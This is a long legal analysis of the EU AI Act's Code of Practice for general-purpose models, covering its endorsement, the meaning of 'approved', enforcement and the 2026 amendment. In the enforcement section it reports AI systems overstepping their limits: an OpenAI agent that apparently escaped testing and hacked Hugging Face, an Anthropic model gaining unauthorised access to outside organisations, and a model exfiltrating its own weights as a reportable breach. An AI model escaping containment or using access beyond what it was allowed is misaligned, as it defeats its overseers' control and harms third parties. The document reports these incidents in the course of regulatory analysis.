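That is a reason to include compensation in a code, but the Board had to decide whether a finished code covered the duties. A code can't fail that test by omitting something the duties don't require, so compensation was the weakest of Belgium's three requests as a ground for calling the Code inadequate.

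The European Parliament's later work on copyright also suggests that Article 53 did not already entitle authors to payment. On 10 March 2026 the Parliament adopted a resolution on copyright and generative AI by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions, according to Cineuropa's *Le Parlement européen envoie un message très clair*. In its reply, the European Commission (2026) says that the Parliament considers the existing framework insufficient and asks for measures to guarantee fair remuneration. The legal affairs committee had already removed a proposal for immediate mandatory compensation, a change COMMUNIA welcomed in *INI on copyright and generative AI* (2026). If Article 53 had already entitled authors to payment, the Parliament could have asked the Commission to enforce it.

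### Whether the copyright chapter covered the duty

Belgium had a better case on opt-outs and illegal sites, because existing law covers both. Article 53(1)(c) requires providers to identify and respect opt-outs, and the 2019 directive lets rightsholders opt out in any "appropriate manner". The Code states that its list of protocols does not limit this right. A signatory could therefore follow the Code's measure on opt-outs and still ignore a valid opt-out. The directive also requires lawful access for mining, whether or not a court has ruled on the site or its owner makes money.

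A strict assessor could have concluded that the copyright chapter covers only part of the duty. The best argument against this is that the Code's first copyright measure requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law as a whole, while the measures on crawlers add specific steps. This is probably enough on Hugenholtz's reading of the duty, but not on a reading that expects the specific measures to catch every valid opt-out.

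Rightsholders had taken a harder line than Belgium. Fortune's *Publishers, journalists, and film producers attack 'fundamentally flawed' plan* (Meyer, 2025) reported on a broad coalition against the third draft that also included major music organisations. UPFI, which represents independent French record producers, published a joint statement in which rightsholders said they would prefer no code at all (UPFI, 2025).

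This position makes sense if a weak code mainly gives companies a respectable document to cite. But without the Code, rightsholders would have lost commitments that cover crawling beyond the EU's borders. Most of the popular models were trained outside the EU, and Hugenholtz describes a continuing dispute among lawyers about whether Article 53 requires a provider to follow EU copyright rules for training done elsewhere. The Code's commitments on crawlers have no territorial limit, so an American company that signs has promised to obey robots.txt wherever it runs its crawlers, which a court might not have required.

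The cultural sector's response to the final version was more measured. Culture Action Europe's *Final AI Code of Practice Published* stressed that the Code is not binding and needs close monitoring. Hugenholtz identifies a weakness in the complaints procedure, which requires signatories to deal with complaints diligently and within a reasonable time but does not specify what they must do when a complaint is justified.

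Open-access groups had the opposite worry about outputs. COMMUNIA feared that companies would install filters that also blocked lawful uses, such as quotation or parody. It welcomed the third draft's narrower focus on "memorisation", where a model stores works it was trained on. The chairs then dropped that term because it had no legal definition, though the final Code still requires safeguards against infringing outputs. In November 2025, a Munich court held in a case between the music rights society GEMA and OpenAI that the mining exception does not allow models to memorise works, which gave rightsholders more on this issue than the Code did.

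### The promise of an early revision

The Commission has apparently never publicly confirmed Matz's account that it accepted the possibility of an early revision. Its Opinion comes closest because, according to Digital Policy Alert, it leaves the Code open to possible adaptation, but that would be equally compatible with a review at the normal time.

In early December 2026, sixteen months after the vote, the European Commission still listed only the Board's August 2025 assessment of the Code, and there was no sign that the Board had assessed a revised version. A revision could still come before the Code's two-year interval ends in the summer of 2027.

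### The other member states

No other government is publicly known to have voted against the Code, abstained or attached a statement to its vote. Matz did not name the "other European countries" that wanted the Code revisited, and their complaints may have differed from Belgium's. They may, for example, have objected to the burden on companies.

The calls to pause the AI Act in 2025 do not reliably show how states voted on the Code either. In June 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause, partly because the Act was about to apply without common standards. The Code was the temporary substitute for those standards for general-purpose models, so this complaint was if anything a reason to approve it. But Swedish rightsholders had given their government reasons to reject it. Sweden's vote is not public, so there is no way to tell which consideration mattered more, or whether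 either did.

A vote against the Code would not have delayed the duties, because the Board had no power to change the date they began. Only the Parliament and the Council could do that, by amending the Act.

The positions of Czechia, Poland, Denmark, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands on the final Code are just as hard to establish. Poland and Denmark each chaired the Board during 2025, but that is not evidence of either government's opinion. The 2023 non-paper is a poor guide to Italy's view of the finished Code, as it is to Germany's.

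## What the endorsement changes in law

The endorsement, which Belgium opposed, changed how a company can prove that it complies with Articles 53 and 55. It did not make the Code binding on anyone, and companies must comply with both articles whether or not they sign.

Article 53(4), which applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, and Article 55(2), which applies to providers of models with systemic risk, contain the same rules on proof. Providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. Following a harmonised standard gives them a presumption of conformity to the extent that the standard covers the relevant duty. Providers that do not adhere to an "approved" code or comply with such a standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

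The word "approved" appears only in the last part, and the Act does not define it.

### What "approved" means

In 2025, "approved" could refer to either procedure in Article 56(6), the adequacy assessment or the implementing act that would have given the Code general validity. The Code received an adequacy assessment but never an implementing act. If only an implementing act counts as approval, there was no approved code in August 2025, and even the signatories had to show alternative means of compliance.

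The wording favours reading "approval" as the implementing act. The original Article 56(6) uses "approve" only in the sentence about that act, and "assess" in the sentence about adequacy. The explanatory statement on codes, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 117*, likewise states that the Commission may "approve a code of practice and give it a general validity". Peukert points out that the Commission once seemed to agree. Its questions and answers on the Code explained that a code approved by implementing act obtains general validity, and that adherence to it then becomes a means of demonstrating compliance.

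In its guidelines of 18 July 2025, the European Commission (2025) tied the benefits of signing the code to the adequacy assessment. It described the implementing act as a further step that it "may" take.

Peukert also prefers this reading because of two older laws that seem to have influenced Article 56. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a data protection authority approves an industry's code of conduct, and the Commission can then give the code general validity by implementing act. Under the Digital Services Act, codes such as the one on disinformation do not need an implementing act.

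The comparison with the GDPR has a weakness. The GDPR uses "approve" for the first step, and the AI Act's drafters, who presumably knew this, chose "assess" instead.

The structure of Articles 53(4) and 55(2) is a better argument that "approved" does not require an implementing act. The first part of each paragraph lets providers rely on a code and does not mention approval. If an implementing act were required, a signatory could rely on an adequate code under the first part but would still have to show *alternative* means of compliance under the last, and it would be unclear what they were an alternative to. The adequacy assessment would also do very little for providers beyond sparing them the common rules that the Commission could write if a code failed.

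The amendment of July 2026 strengthens this argument. It removed general validity from the Act, but Article 55(2) still refers to "an approved code of practice", according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The adequacy assessment is now the only procedure that phrase can sensibly describe. The amendment doesn't prove what "approved" meant a year earlier, but the old wording is unlikely to decide many cases because the amendment entered into force six days before the Commission could fine anyone.

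The adequacy reading is therefore the stronger one. The choice of reading also matters less than it appears to, because on the stricter reading a signatory could have offered the Code itself as its alternative means of compliance. The Commission had just publicly called the Code adequate and could hardly have refused. Participants in the drafting do not seem to have worried about the distinction. *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, by Partnership on AI, a non-profit that had contributed to the Code, simply describes it as approved.

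### From an unendorsed text to a harmonised standard

A document that explains how to comply with Articles 53 and 55 can have four different levels of legal effect.

| Status | A provider that follows the text | A provider that does not | Has it existed for general-purpose models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code without an endorsement | Has to convince the Commission that the text is good enough | Is no worse off | Yes, from 10 to 31 July 2025 |
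| Code found adequate | Can use the code to demonstrate compliance | Must show alternative adequate means | Yes, since 1 August 2025 |
| Code with general validity | Can use the code to demonstrate compliance | Has no other way to demonstrate compliance, on Peukert's reading | No |
| Harmonised standard | Has a presumption of conformity | Must show compliance in another way | No |

The second row and the last differ in who has to prove what. Suppose thieves copy the weights of a model whose provider carried out every cybersecurity measure in the Code. Article 55 requires "adequate" protection. If the provider had followed a harmonised standard on cybersecurity, the Commission would have to presume that the protection was adequate unless it could show otherwise. The Code creates no such presumption. The provider's adherence is good evidence, but the Commission can weigh it against other facts,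 such as warnings the provider ignored.

The Code's objectives include the caveat that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. This makes sense because a provider that judges its own risks can follow every step of the process and still reach a bad decision. The AI Office and the Board approved the process in August 2025, before many of the signatories' current models existed.

Codes under the GDPR have a similarly modest effect. A company can cite its adherence to an approved code to help show that it complies, and data protection authorities take adherence into account when they set fines.

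The Code's legal role is also temporary, though harmonised standards may not replace it. In the guidelines, the European Commission says it could adopt "common specifications" by implementing act if the standards bodies are late or produce unsatisfactory standards. Neither replacement looks imminent, because the Commission had not requested a standard for general-purpose models when Peukert wrote about the Code.

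### What general validity would have meant

The Act did not explain what effect general validity would have. In Peukert's view, a code with this status would still have been a tool for demonstrating compliance, but it would have been the only one available to any provider, including those that had not signed. Peukert therefore thought the Commission should grant general validity only to a code that had proved itself in practice, and only if no adequate alternative had emerged.

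The best argument that general validity affects companies outside the code is that it is otherwise hard to see what it added. Under the GDPR, a national authority approves a code, and the Commission extends it to the rest of the EU by giving it general validity. But a code of practice under the AI Act covers the whole EU from the start.

However, under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), providers outside an approved code can show alternative means of compliance. The articles make no exception for codes with general validity, which would clearly still have been approved codes. Peukert's reading would have removed this option, which the Act expressly gives providers, and made a voluntary code compulsory in practice. A company that objected would have had a good case. The GDPR comparison also weakens Peukert's reading, because a company can stay outside a GDPR code even after the Commission has given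 the code general validity.

A harmonised standard helps a company that follows it more than general validity would have, because it gives the company a presumption of conformity. But if Peukert is right, general validity would have been harsher on a company that did not follow the code, so it cannot simply be ranked below a standard. It would have put Meta, which refused to sign, in almost the same position as the signatories.

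### The benefits for signatories

The Commission promises signatories several advantages, but only some of them come from the Act:

- Signatories can use the Code to demonstrate compliance. This comes from Articles 53(4) and 55(2).
- The Commission will focus its enforcement on whether they adhere to the Code. This is a promise in the guidelines.
- They can expect fewer requests for information and for access to their models. The guidelines express this as a warning to other providers, who may receive more requests because the AI Office knows less about how they comply.
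- The Commission may reduce a fine in view of commitments that a signatory has carried out. The guidelines base this on Article 101(1), the Act's rule on fines.
- They will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance in another way. The European Commission promises this on its page about the Code.
- They can take part in the Signatory Taskforce, a group chaired by the AI Office that is meant to keep the application of the Code consistent. The same page describes it.

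Article 101(1) of the Act requires the Commission to take commitments in codes of practice into account when it sets fines, whereas the guidelines leave this to the Commission's discretion. Neither text specifies how much such commitments should reduce a fine.

The promises about enforcement are weaker, because guidelines are not legislation and the Commission can amend or withdraw them. But the EU courts have long held that the Commission can't depart from its own published guidelines in an individual case without giving reasons compatible with equal treatment. A signatory that received as many routine requests as a company outside the Code would have grounds to complain.

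A focus on adherence also has a drawback for signatories, because the AI Office will check whether they take the specific measures they promised, some of which arguably go beyond the Act. Breaking a commitment is not in itself an infringement, since the Commission can fine a provider only for breaching the Act or failing to cooperate with its enforcement. For example, a signatory that reports a death after twelve days has missed the Code's ten-day deadline, but it may still have reported "without undue delay" as Article 55 requires. It would have to explain the delay, which would be harder because it had agreed to the deadline.

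### Signing only part of the Code

Article 56(7) allows only providers without systemic-risk models to sign part of the code, by leaving out the Safety and Security chapter. It does not provide for xAI's choice to sign only that chapter.

In its guidelines, the European Commission accepts partial signatures of the Code of Practice, but a provider that opts out of a chapter loses the benefits for the duties in that chapter. One could argue that a company should have to follow the whole code to rely on any of it, because the signature form refers to "the Code of Practice" as one document and the Commission spoke of a single code throughout the drafting.

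Peukert concludes that there are in effect three codes, and that a company should also be able to sign only the Transparency chapter or only the Copyright chapter. This seems right, because each chapter covers separate duties, and a gap in xAI's copyright policy does not make its incident reports less reliable. The guidelines also let a provider without systemic-risk models sign the Safety and Security chapter, which is presumably how some small firms became full signatories.

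### Three providers and the same duties

Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed one chapter, and Meta signed none of it. The table compares what each company has to show, assuming all three offer a model with systemic risk in the EU.

| Duty | Google | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy, Article 53(1)(c) | That it carries out the five measures in the Copyright chapter | That its own policy is an adequate way to comply with EU copyright law and respect opt-outs | The same as xAI |
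| Serious incidents, Article 55(1)(c) | That it tracks incidents and reports them by the Code's deadlines | The same as Google | That its own procedure leads to reports without undue delay |
| Summary of training content, Article 53(1)(d) | That it has published the AI Office's template | The same | The same |

To show that it meets the copyright duty, for example, Google can describe what its crawlers do and cite the relevant measure in the Code. It does not have to argue that obeying robots.txt is a suitable way to respect opt-outs, because the assessors have already accepted this. If Google's crawlers ignored robots.txt, the AI Office could ask the company why they departed from its commitment.

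xAI and Meta have to make the argument themselves. In the guidelines, the European Commission expects providers in their position to report their measures to the AI Office and explain how these ensure compliance. It suggests a gap analysis, a comparison of the provider's measures with those in the Code.

Suppose Meta respected opt-outs through a register in which rightsholders list their works, but its crawlers did not obey robots.txt. A gap analysis would identify this as a difference from the Code, which requires crawlers to obey robots.txt. Meta would then have to show that the register lets it find and respect opt-outs well enough to comply with Article 53. This would be difficult because many publishers have opted out only through robots.txt, and copyright law lets them choose any appropriate method.

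Refusing to sign could help a provider avoid the Code's technical safeguards against infringing outputs, which in Hugenholtz's view go beyond existing copyright rules. Google has promised these safeguards by signing. Meta, which did not sign, could leave them out, record the gap and argue that Article 53 does not require them. A provider outside the Code has to explain more about how it complies, but it only has to comply with the Act.

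The advantage is smaller for serious incidents. Meta does not have to follow the Code's deadlines of two to fifteen days. But the guidelines give the AI Office's view that Article 55 itself covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying its own weights out of the company's systems. Meta would therefore have to report such a breach. An official deciding whether Meta reported too late will naturally look at the five-day deadline that other companies have accepted.

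The Code has thus become a benchmark even for companies that rejected it. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers before the AI Office, makes a stronger claim in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*: the Office now expects companies either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. Mätzler's summary may be looser than the Office's own position. Taken literally, it would be wrong, because providers that haven't signed the Code have to comply with Articles 53 and 55, not with the chapters.

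### The Commission's powers since August 2026

For the first year, none of these differences could lead to a penalty. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require providers to reduce risks and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

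According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in serious cases. It can fine a provider for ignoring a request for information, answering it inaccurately or refusing access to a model.

The procedural rules followed a few days later, in a Commission regulation that entered into force on 10 August 2026. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises the regulation, which covers how providers must give access to a model and how the Commission selects independent experts to help evaluate it. It also sets out the rights of a provider that may face a fine, such as the right to see the file and to comment in writing on preliminary findings. The Commission records in the preamble that the regulation follows the opinion of the Artificial Intelligence Committee, in which member states vote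 on implementing acts. Member states therefore used the formal voting procedure for the rules on fining providers, but never for the Code.

Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The guidelines apply this grace period to those models "throughout their entire lifecycle", so a provider may be able to argue that it still covers an updated version. Wilson Sonsini advises companies to work out which of their models qualify and to write down why.

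The guidelines also exempt providers of older models from retraining them or making them unlearn material if this is impossible for past actions, if information about the training data is missing, or if retrieving that information would be disproportionately difficult. Providers must disclose and justify any such problem in their copyright policy and training-content summary. This is a large concession for rightsholders, since much of the training they object to took place before August 2025.

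The Commission unit that evaluates models has 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The promise to focus on whether signatories follow the Code is convenient for so small a team, because checking specific commitments takes less work than examining each company's own methods from scratch.

Companies that build products on a model have a right to report its provider for breaches of Articles 53 to 55, as the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes. The Act gives authors and publishers no equivalent right. They can complain to a signatory through the contact that the Copyright chapter requires, but Meta and xAI have not promised to provide one.

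### How the Commission has used its powers

Before August 2026 the AI Office relied on what it calls "technical compliance dialogues", and Wilson Sonsini reports that these remain its preferred first step. But the Office soon used its formal powers too. According to Mätzler, it sent its first requests for information on 24 August and asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions about Article 55.

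The requests mainly concerned security practices and copyright compliance. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give external evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the copyright requests went to developers that had not published the training summary or had not answered informal questions.

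A company that does not reply to a first request can expect a second, and then a fine if it ignores that one too. There was no public sign of a fine by early December 2026.

OpenAI and Anthropic, both full signatories, soon came under particular scrutiny. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent had escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that providers needed to get their advanced models under control. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quotes him as adding that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases.

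In October, Virkkunen confirmed that the AI Office had sent requests for information. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, OpenAI and Anthropic received them after the Office found that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. These may be the requests Euractiv described in August, since the subjects match.

Signing the Code did not protect either company from formal questions. The Commission's promise that signatories would generally get fewer requests still has some value, since a regulator would be expected to react to incidents like these whoever was responsible. Virkkunen also told Euractiv that some providers had received no request because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them for months. Such dialogue seems to matter more than signing, though signing probably makes it easier.

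The incidents also raised doubts about whether the Act applies. Legal experts in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) question how far the Commission's powers extend, and *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) asks whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The Act's definition excludes research models not yet on the market, so a company could argue that Article 55 did not yet apply to the escaped model.

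The Commission has a reasonable answer. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate risks from a model's development as well as its release and use, and that duty would achieve little if it began only after development ended. This answer is stronger for a model that the provider later sells in the EU than for one it never releases. The Commission can also ask a signatory whether it followed its own Safety and Security Framework, but it could not fine the signatory solely for failing to do so if the Act did not apply.

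### Whether a court could review the endorsement

The direct way to challenge an EU measure is an action for annulment before the EU courts in Luxembourg. The courts accept such actions only against measures intended to have legal effects on others, and the EU treaties expressly exclude "recommendations and opinions".

The Commission called its assessment of the Code an Opinion, but the courts look at what a measure does, whatever it is called. If "approved" means "assessed as adequate", the assessment has a legal effect, because it determines whether a provider can rely on the Code or has to show alternative means of compliance. Peukert even argues that the two positive assessments made the Code part of EU law. But nobody has to follow the Code, and the Commission can still find that a signatory has broken the Act. A court could reasonably have decided either way on whether the assessment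 had legal effects.

The Board's assessment would have been harder to challenge, since it may have had no legal effect of its own.

Member states, the European Parliament and the Council can bring an action for annulment without showing that a measure affects them. Belgium was therefore the obvious claimant, and it could have argued that the copyright chapter covered only part of the duty in Article 53. The time limit is two months plus ten days for distance, and it expired in October 2025. There is no sign that Belgium or anyone else went to court.

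To challenge a measure, companies and associations have to show that it concerns them directly, and usually individually as well. A rightsholder would have struggled to do so, because the endorsement did not change its claims under copyright law. Meta would have had a similar problem, because it would have had to prove its compliance even without the endorsement, though with no official text for comparison.

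An indirect challenge remains possible, because national courts can ask the Court of Justice whether an EU measure is valid even if nobody could have brought an action for annulment against it. In 2021 the Court accepted such a question about European Banking Authority guidelines, after ruling that the French banking federation could not have challenged them directly. The Court has also interpreted harmonised standards, which private bodies write, because it considers them part of EU law. It could plausibly treat the Code the same way.

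Such a case might begin with a photographer suing a signatory for ignoring a "no AI training" tag in an image file. If the company replied that the Code did not require it to recognise the tag, the national court could ask what the Code means or whether the assessment was valid. It might not need to, because the Copyright chapter leaves copyright law unaffected and the court could decide the case on that law alone.

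A dispute over a fine is more likely to bring the Code before a judge. A provider can challenge a fine in the EU courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. A signatory would rely on the endorsement as part of its defence. A company that had not signed might argue that the Commission had treated measures in the Code that go beyond the Act as legal duties. Peukert doubts that the question of partial signatures will ever reach the Court, because companies benefit from choosing which chapters to sign and the Commission accepts the practice.

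Even then, the judges would probably check only whether the Commission got its facts right, gave adequate reasons and avoided obvious errors, as they usually do in technically complex matters, rather than repeat the assessment. Belgium's complaint about the definition of pirate sites concerns the meaning of existing copyright law, so it would have had a better chance than a disagreement over the best way to evaluate a model. If a court struck down the endorsement, signatories could still offer the Code as their alternative adequate means of compliance, and the Commission could accept it.

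## How the 2026 amendment moved the assessment to the Commission

The original Article 56(6) applied for just under a year. It took effect on 2 August 2025, the day after the endorsement of the Code, and the Digital Omnibus on AI replaced it on 27 July 2026. The Official Journal text on EUR-Lex and the marked-up version by Osborne Clarke agree on what changed:

| Task in Article 56(6) | Until 26 July 2026 | Since 27 July 2026 |
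|---|---|---|
| Monitoring how well signatories achieve a code's objectives | AI Office and Board | Commission and Board |
| Assessing whether a code covers Articles 53 and 55 | AI Office and Board | Commission, "taking utmost account of the opinion of the Board" |
| Monitoring whether a code achieves its objectives | AI Office and Board | Commission, on the same terms |
| Publishing the assessment | AI Office and Board | Commission |
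| Giving a code general validity | Commission, by implementing act under the examination procedure | Nobody |

Under the amendment, the Board no longer assesses codes itself but gives an opinion, and the Commission decides. The amendment also replaces "AI Office" with "Commission", which has no legal effect because the Act already treats the two as the same.

The test is the same, so the doubts about what it means to "cover the obligations" remain. The legislators also did not change the other eight paragraphs of Article 56. In the amended text that EU AI Act reproduces, the AI Office and the Board must still aim for a code that covers the obligations, but they no longer jointly assess whether it does.

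### From the Commission's proposal to the final law

The Commission proposed the change on 19 November 2025, less than four months after it and the Board had first used the procedure. The memorandum to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) explains the amendments to codes of practice in one sentence, which describes them as removing the Commission's power to give codes general validity. It does not mention that the Board would also stop being a joint assessor, although the draft article made both changes. The Commission prepared no impact assessment, because it considered all the amendments in the package technical.

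The Commission gave up the power because, it said, the EU should adopt harmonised conditions by implementing act "only where strictly necessary". This argument is weak, since the power was optional and the Commission had never used it, so deleting it saved no work. Companies that have not signed the Code did benefit, because they no longer have to worry that general validity might one day make the Code compulsory for them in practice.

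The proposal also contained a drafting mistake. It was meant to remove the power to grant general validity, which was in the second subparagraph of Article 56(6), but it replaced only the first. Taken literally, it would have left the power in place. The Cypriot Presidency, which led the negotiations among governments in the first half of 2026, had corrected this by 5 March. Its third compromise draft, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), replaced all of Article 56(6).

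The third draft also gave a better reason for dropping the implementing act. Codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity, so they do not strictly need formal approval. The Council of the European Union's Presidency note *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026) describes this only as further justification. The draft came out a week after governments' deadline for commenting on the previous one, so some may well have asked why the committee vote had to be removed.

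The argument is partly fair, since a qualified-majority vote is a heavy procedure for a voluntary document. But an approved code still has some effect, even if it is "limited", because under Articles 53(4) and 55(2) it determines who has to show alternative means of compliance. The argument also concerns only the implementing act, so it does not justify ending the Board's part in the assessment. If anything, removing the committee vote was a reason to strengthen the Board.

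There were also decent reasons for that change, though neither the memorandum nor the recital contains them. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, and the old text had no rule for resolving disagreements between the two assessors.

### Where governments resisted

The sentence that moved the assessment to the Commission went from the proposal into the final law unchanged, although governments did not accept everything the Commission wanted. Agence Europe's *EU Council puts brakes on Commission’s ambitions to simplify AI Act* reported on the first compromise draft, which governments were due to discuss on 30 January 2026. The second draft went further, and Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* described it as limiting the AI Office.

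The Presidency also expanded the Board's role elsewhere. According to its note of 13 February 2026, the second draft required the Commission to involve the Board when preparing guidelines. The third draft required the Commission to take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion in its guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after their release. The Commission's proposal had not given the Board a say in that guidance. In Article 56(6), by contrast, the phrase "utmost account" replaced a power the Board already had.

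Governments pushed back more on the codes under Article 50(7), which cover marking and labelling AI-generated content, such as deepfakes. The Commission's proposal let the Commission assess these codes and did not mention the Board, although it referred to the procedure in Article 56(6). A Council of the European Union note records a change to ensure "sufficient Member States' involvement" through the Board. The notes on the second and third drafts do not mention this change, so it probably dates from the first draft.

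By March the Council's draft of Article 50(7) read "the Commission and the Board may assess". The Board would therefore have shared the assessment of labelling codes but only given an opinion on general-purpose codes, even though labelling codes were supposed to follow the procedure for general-purpose codes. The final law removed this mismatch in the Commission's favour by having the Commission assess both kinds of code and the Board give an opinion. Governments did get the Board named in Article 50(7), and the Commission now "shall" assess labelling codes, where the proposal had "may".

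The most likely explanation for defending the Board's role in one article and not in the other is that different bodies enforce them. National authorities supervise many of the organisations that have to label AI-generated content, such as a newspaper that publishes text from somebody else's AI system, and would have to decide whether following the code was good enough. The Commission makes that decision for general-purpose models.

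### What France and Germany contributed

The Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus and Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2025) compiles the first comments, due by 5 December 2025, from 14 member states, including Germany and Belgium but not France. All three countries were among the 21 that commented on the second draft by late February.

The Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the general comments that opened seven governments' February submissions. None of these comments mentioned codes of practice. Denmark and Ireland wanted fixed dates for the high-risk rules. Belgium supported a Spanish proposal to ban another type of AI system but did not want it to delay the package, and Finland warned against additions that would cause delays. Germany called its views preliminary and referred to its October 2025 position paper and January comments.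 France made no general comment.

These comments give an idea of French and German priorities, but they don't establish what either government thought of Article 56(6). The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, and a government that wanted to postpone them had good reason not to hold up the package over a code it had already endorsed. France had also wanted to handle the postponement separately from deeper changes to the Act. If it had succeeded, the rewrite of Article 56(6) might have had to wait.

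The Council agreed its negotiating position on the amendment on 13 March, and the European Parliament (2026) adopted its amendments on 26 March. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* dates the informal negotiations to 6 May and the approval by member states' ambassadors to 13 May. The Parliament adopted the agreed text on 16 June. The amendment appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the Act's general start date of 2 August.

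### What member states lost and what they kept

On the better reading of the old text, a code needed a positive assessment from both the AI Office and the Board, so 14 states could stop one. Under the amendment, the Commission can find a revised code adequate even if 14 states, or all 27, tell it that the code fails to cover Article 55.

The Commission would still need good reasons to depart from a negative opinion. In a 2016 telecoms case, the Court of Justice considered a Commission recommendation of which national regulators had to take "utmost account". A regulator could depart from the recommendation if it did not suit the circumstances, but it had to explain why. The same logic would presumably apply here, where the Commission is the one that must take utmost account of an opinion. If it disregarded a negative opinion without answering it, a company or government that later challenged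 the assessment would have a useful argument.

An even closer comparison is the advisory procedure in the general rules on implementing acts, which is weaker than the examination procedure. A committee of member states gives an opinion by simple majority, and the Commission decides, taking "the utmost account" of it. The Board also votes by simple majority. In effect, the amendment gave governments something like the advisory procedure for every code and removed the examination procedure that the Commission could have used for some codes.

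The loss of that committee vote had limited practical effect on member states. They had no way to demand a vote, because only the Commission could start the procedure, and it never did.

The amendment took very little power from a single dissenting government. Belgium could not have stopped the Code alone under either the 2025 rules or the new ones. The change matters only if a majority of the Board opposes a code or if no view gets 14 votes. Under the old text, a divided Board could have left a code's status unresolved, but now the Commission can go ahead.

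The amendment also made the process a little less open. The old text required both assessors to publish their assessment. The new Article 56(6) requires only the Commission to publish, and does not require the Board's opinion to be released. A critical opinion could therefore remain unknown unless the Board or one of its members made it public.

Governments kept a binding vote on the common rules for Articles 53 and 55 that the Commission may write if it finds a code inadequate, because it must adopt them by implementing act under the examination procedure. This option seems to remain available after 2 August 2025. Paragraph 9 allows common rules if nobody can finish a code by 2 August 2025, or "if the AI Office deems it is not adequate", and the second "if" makes more sense as a separate condition without a date.

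On that reading, member states now have a stronger formal role when a code fails than when it passes. If the Commission decided in 2028, for example, that the Code's cybersecurity measures were far out of date, it could propose binding rules, and member states would vote on them.

### What "approved" means now

The legislators deleted the only sentence in Article 56 that used the verb "approve", but Articles 53(4) and 55(2) still refer to an "approved" code of practice.

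Recital 41 of the amendment comes close to settling what the word means. Under it, providers should be able to rely on codes "assessed as adequate" under Article 56(6). The recital also cites Articles 53(4) and 54(2), but the second is almost certainly a mistake for Article 55(2), since Article 54(2) is about the representatives that foreign providers must appoint in the EU. The mistake was already in the Presidency's draft of 5 March, and nobody corrected it. Osborne Clarke's version has a footnote at Article 54(2) that refers readers to the recital.

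With general validity gone, the adequacy assessment is the only kind of approval left for "approved" in the last part of Article 53(4) to refer to. This holds even if the recital concerns only the first part, on who may rely on a code. The Commission's usage supports this reading. Its June 2026 announcement of the labelling code, reproduced in the European Office of Cyprus' *Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, refers to a future point when the Commission and the Board "approve the Code as adequate".

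An approved code is now one that the Commission has assessed as adequate. Since the Commission makes that assessment alone, a negative opinion from the Board would not prevent approval.

The 2025 endorsement remains valid under the amendment. The amended Article 56 does not require the Commission to repeat earlier assessments, and a new procedure does not normally undo decisions made under the old one. Even if the new procedure had to be followed, it would take very little work, because the Commission has already published its own positive Opinion on the Code and the Board has agreed with it. The amendment does, however, rule out any later implementing act to approve the Code.

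### The second assessment, in July 2026

Before the new rules entered into force, the Commission and the Board used the old procedure once more, to assess a second code. This code concerns the marking and labelling duties in Article 50 of the Act. Providers of AI systems must mark AI-generated content so that machines can detect it, and "deployers", the organisations that use the systems, must label deepfakes and certain texts on matters of public interest.

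Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board adopted Code of Practice* reports that the AI Office called for participants on 4 September 2025. Six independent experts wrote the text, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary code of practice*. The European Commission announced the final version on 10 June 2026 in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*.

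| | General-purpose AI code | Code on AI-generated content |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of the final text | 10 July 2025 | 10 June 2026 |
| Nearest listed Board meeting | 30 June, ten days before publication | 11 June, the day after publication |
| Joint announcement that the code was adequate | 1 August 2025 | 9 July 2026 |
| Start of the duties | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
| Time between announcement and start | One day | 24 days |

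The Commission's Opinion on the second code and the amending law are both dated 8 July. But the law entered into force only on 27 July, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. The original wording of Article 56(6) therefore still applied, which made the Board a joint assessor.

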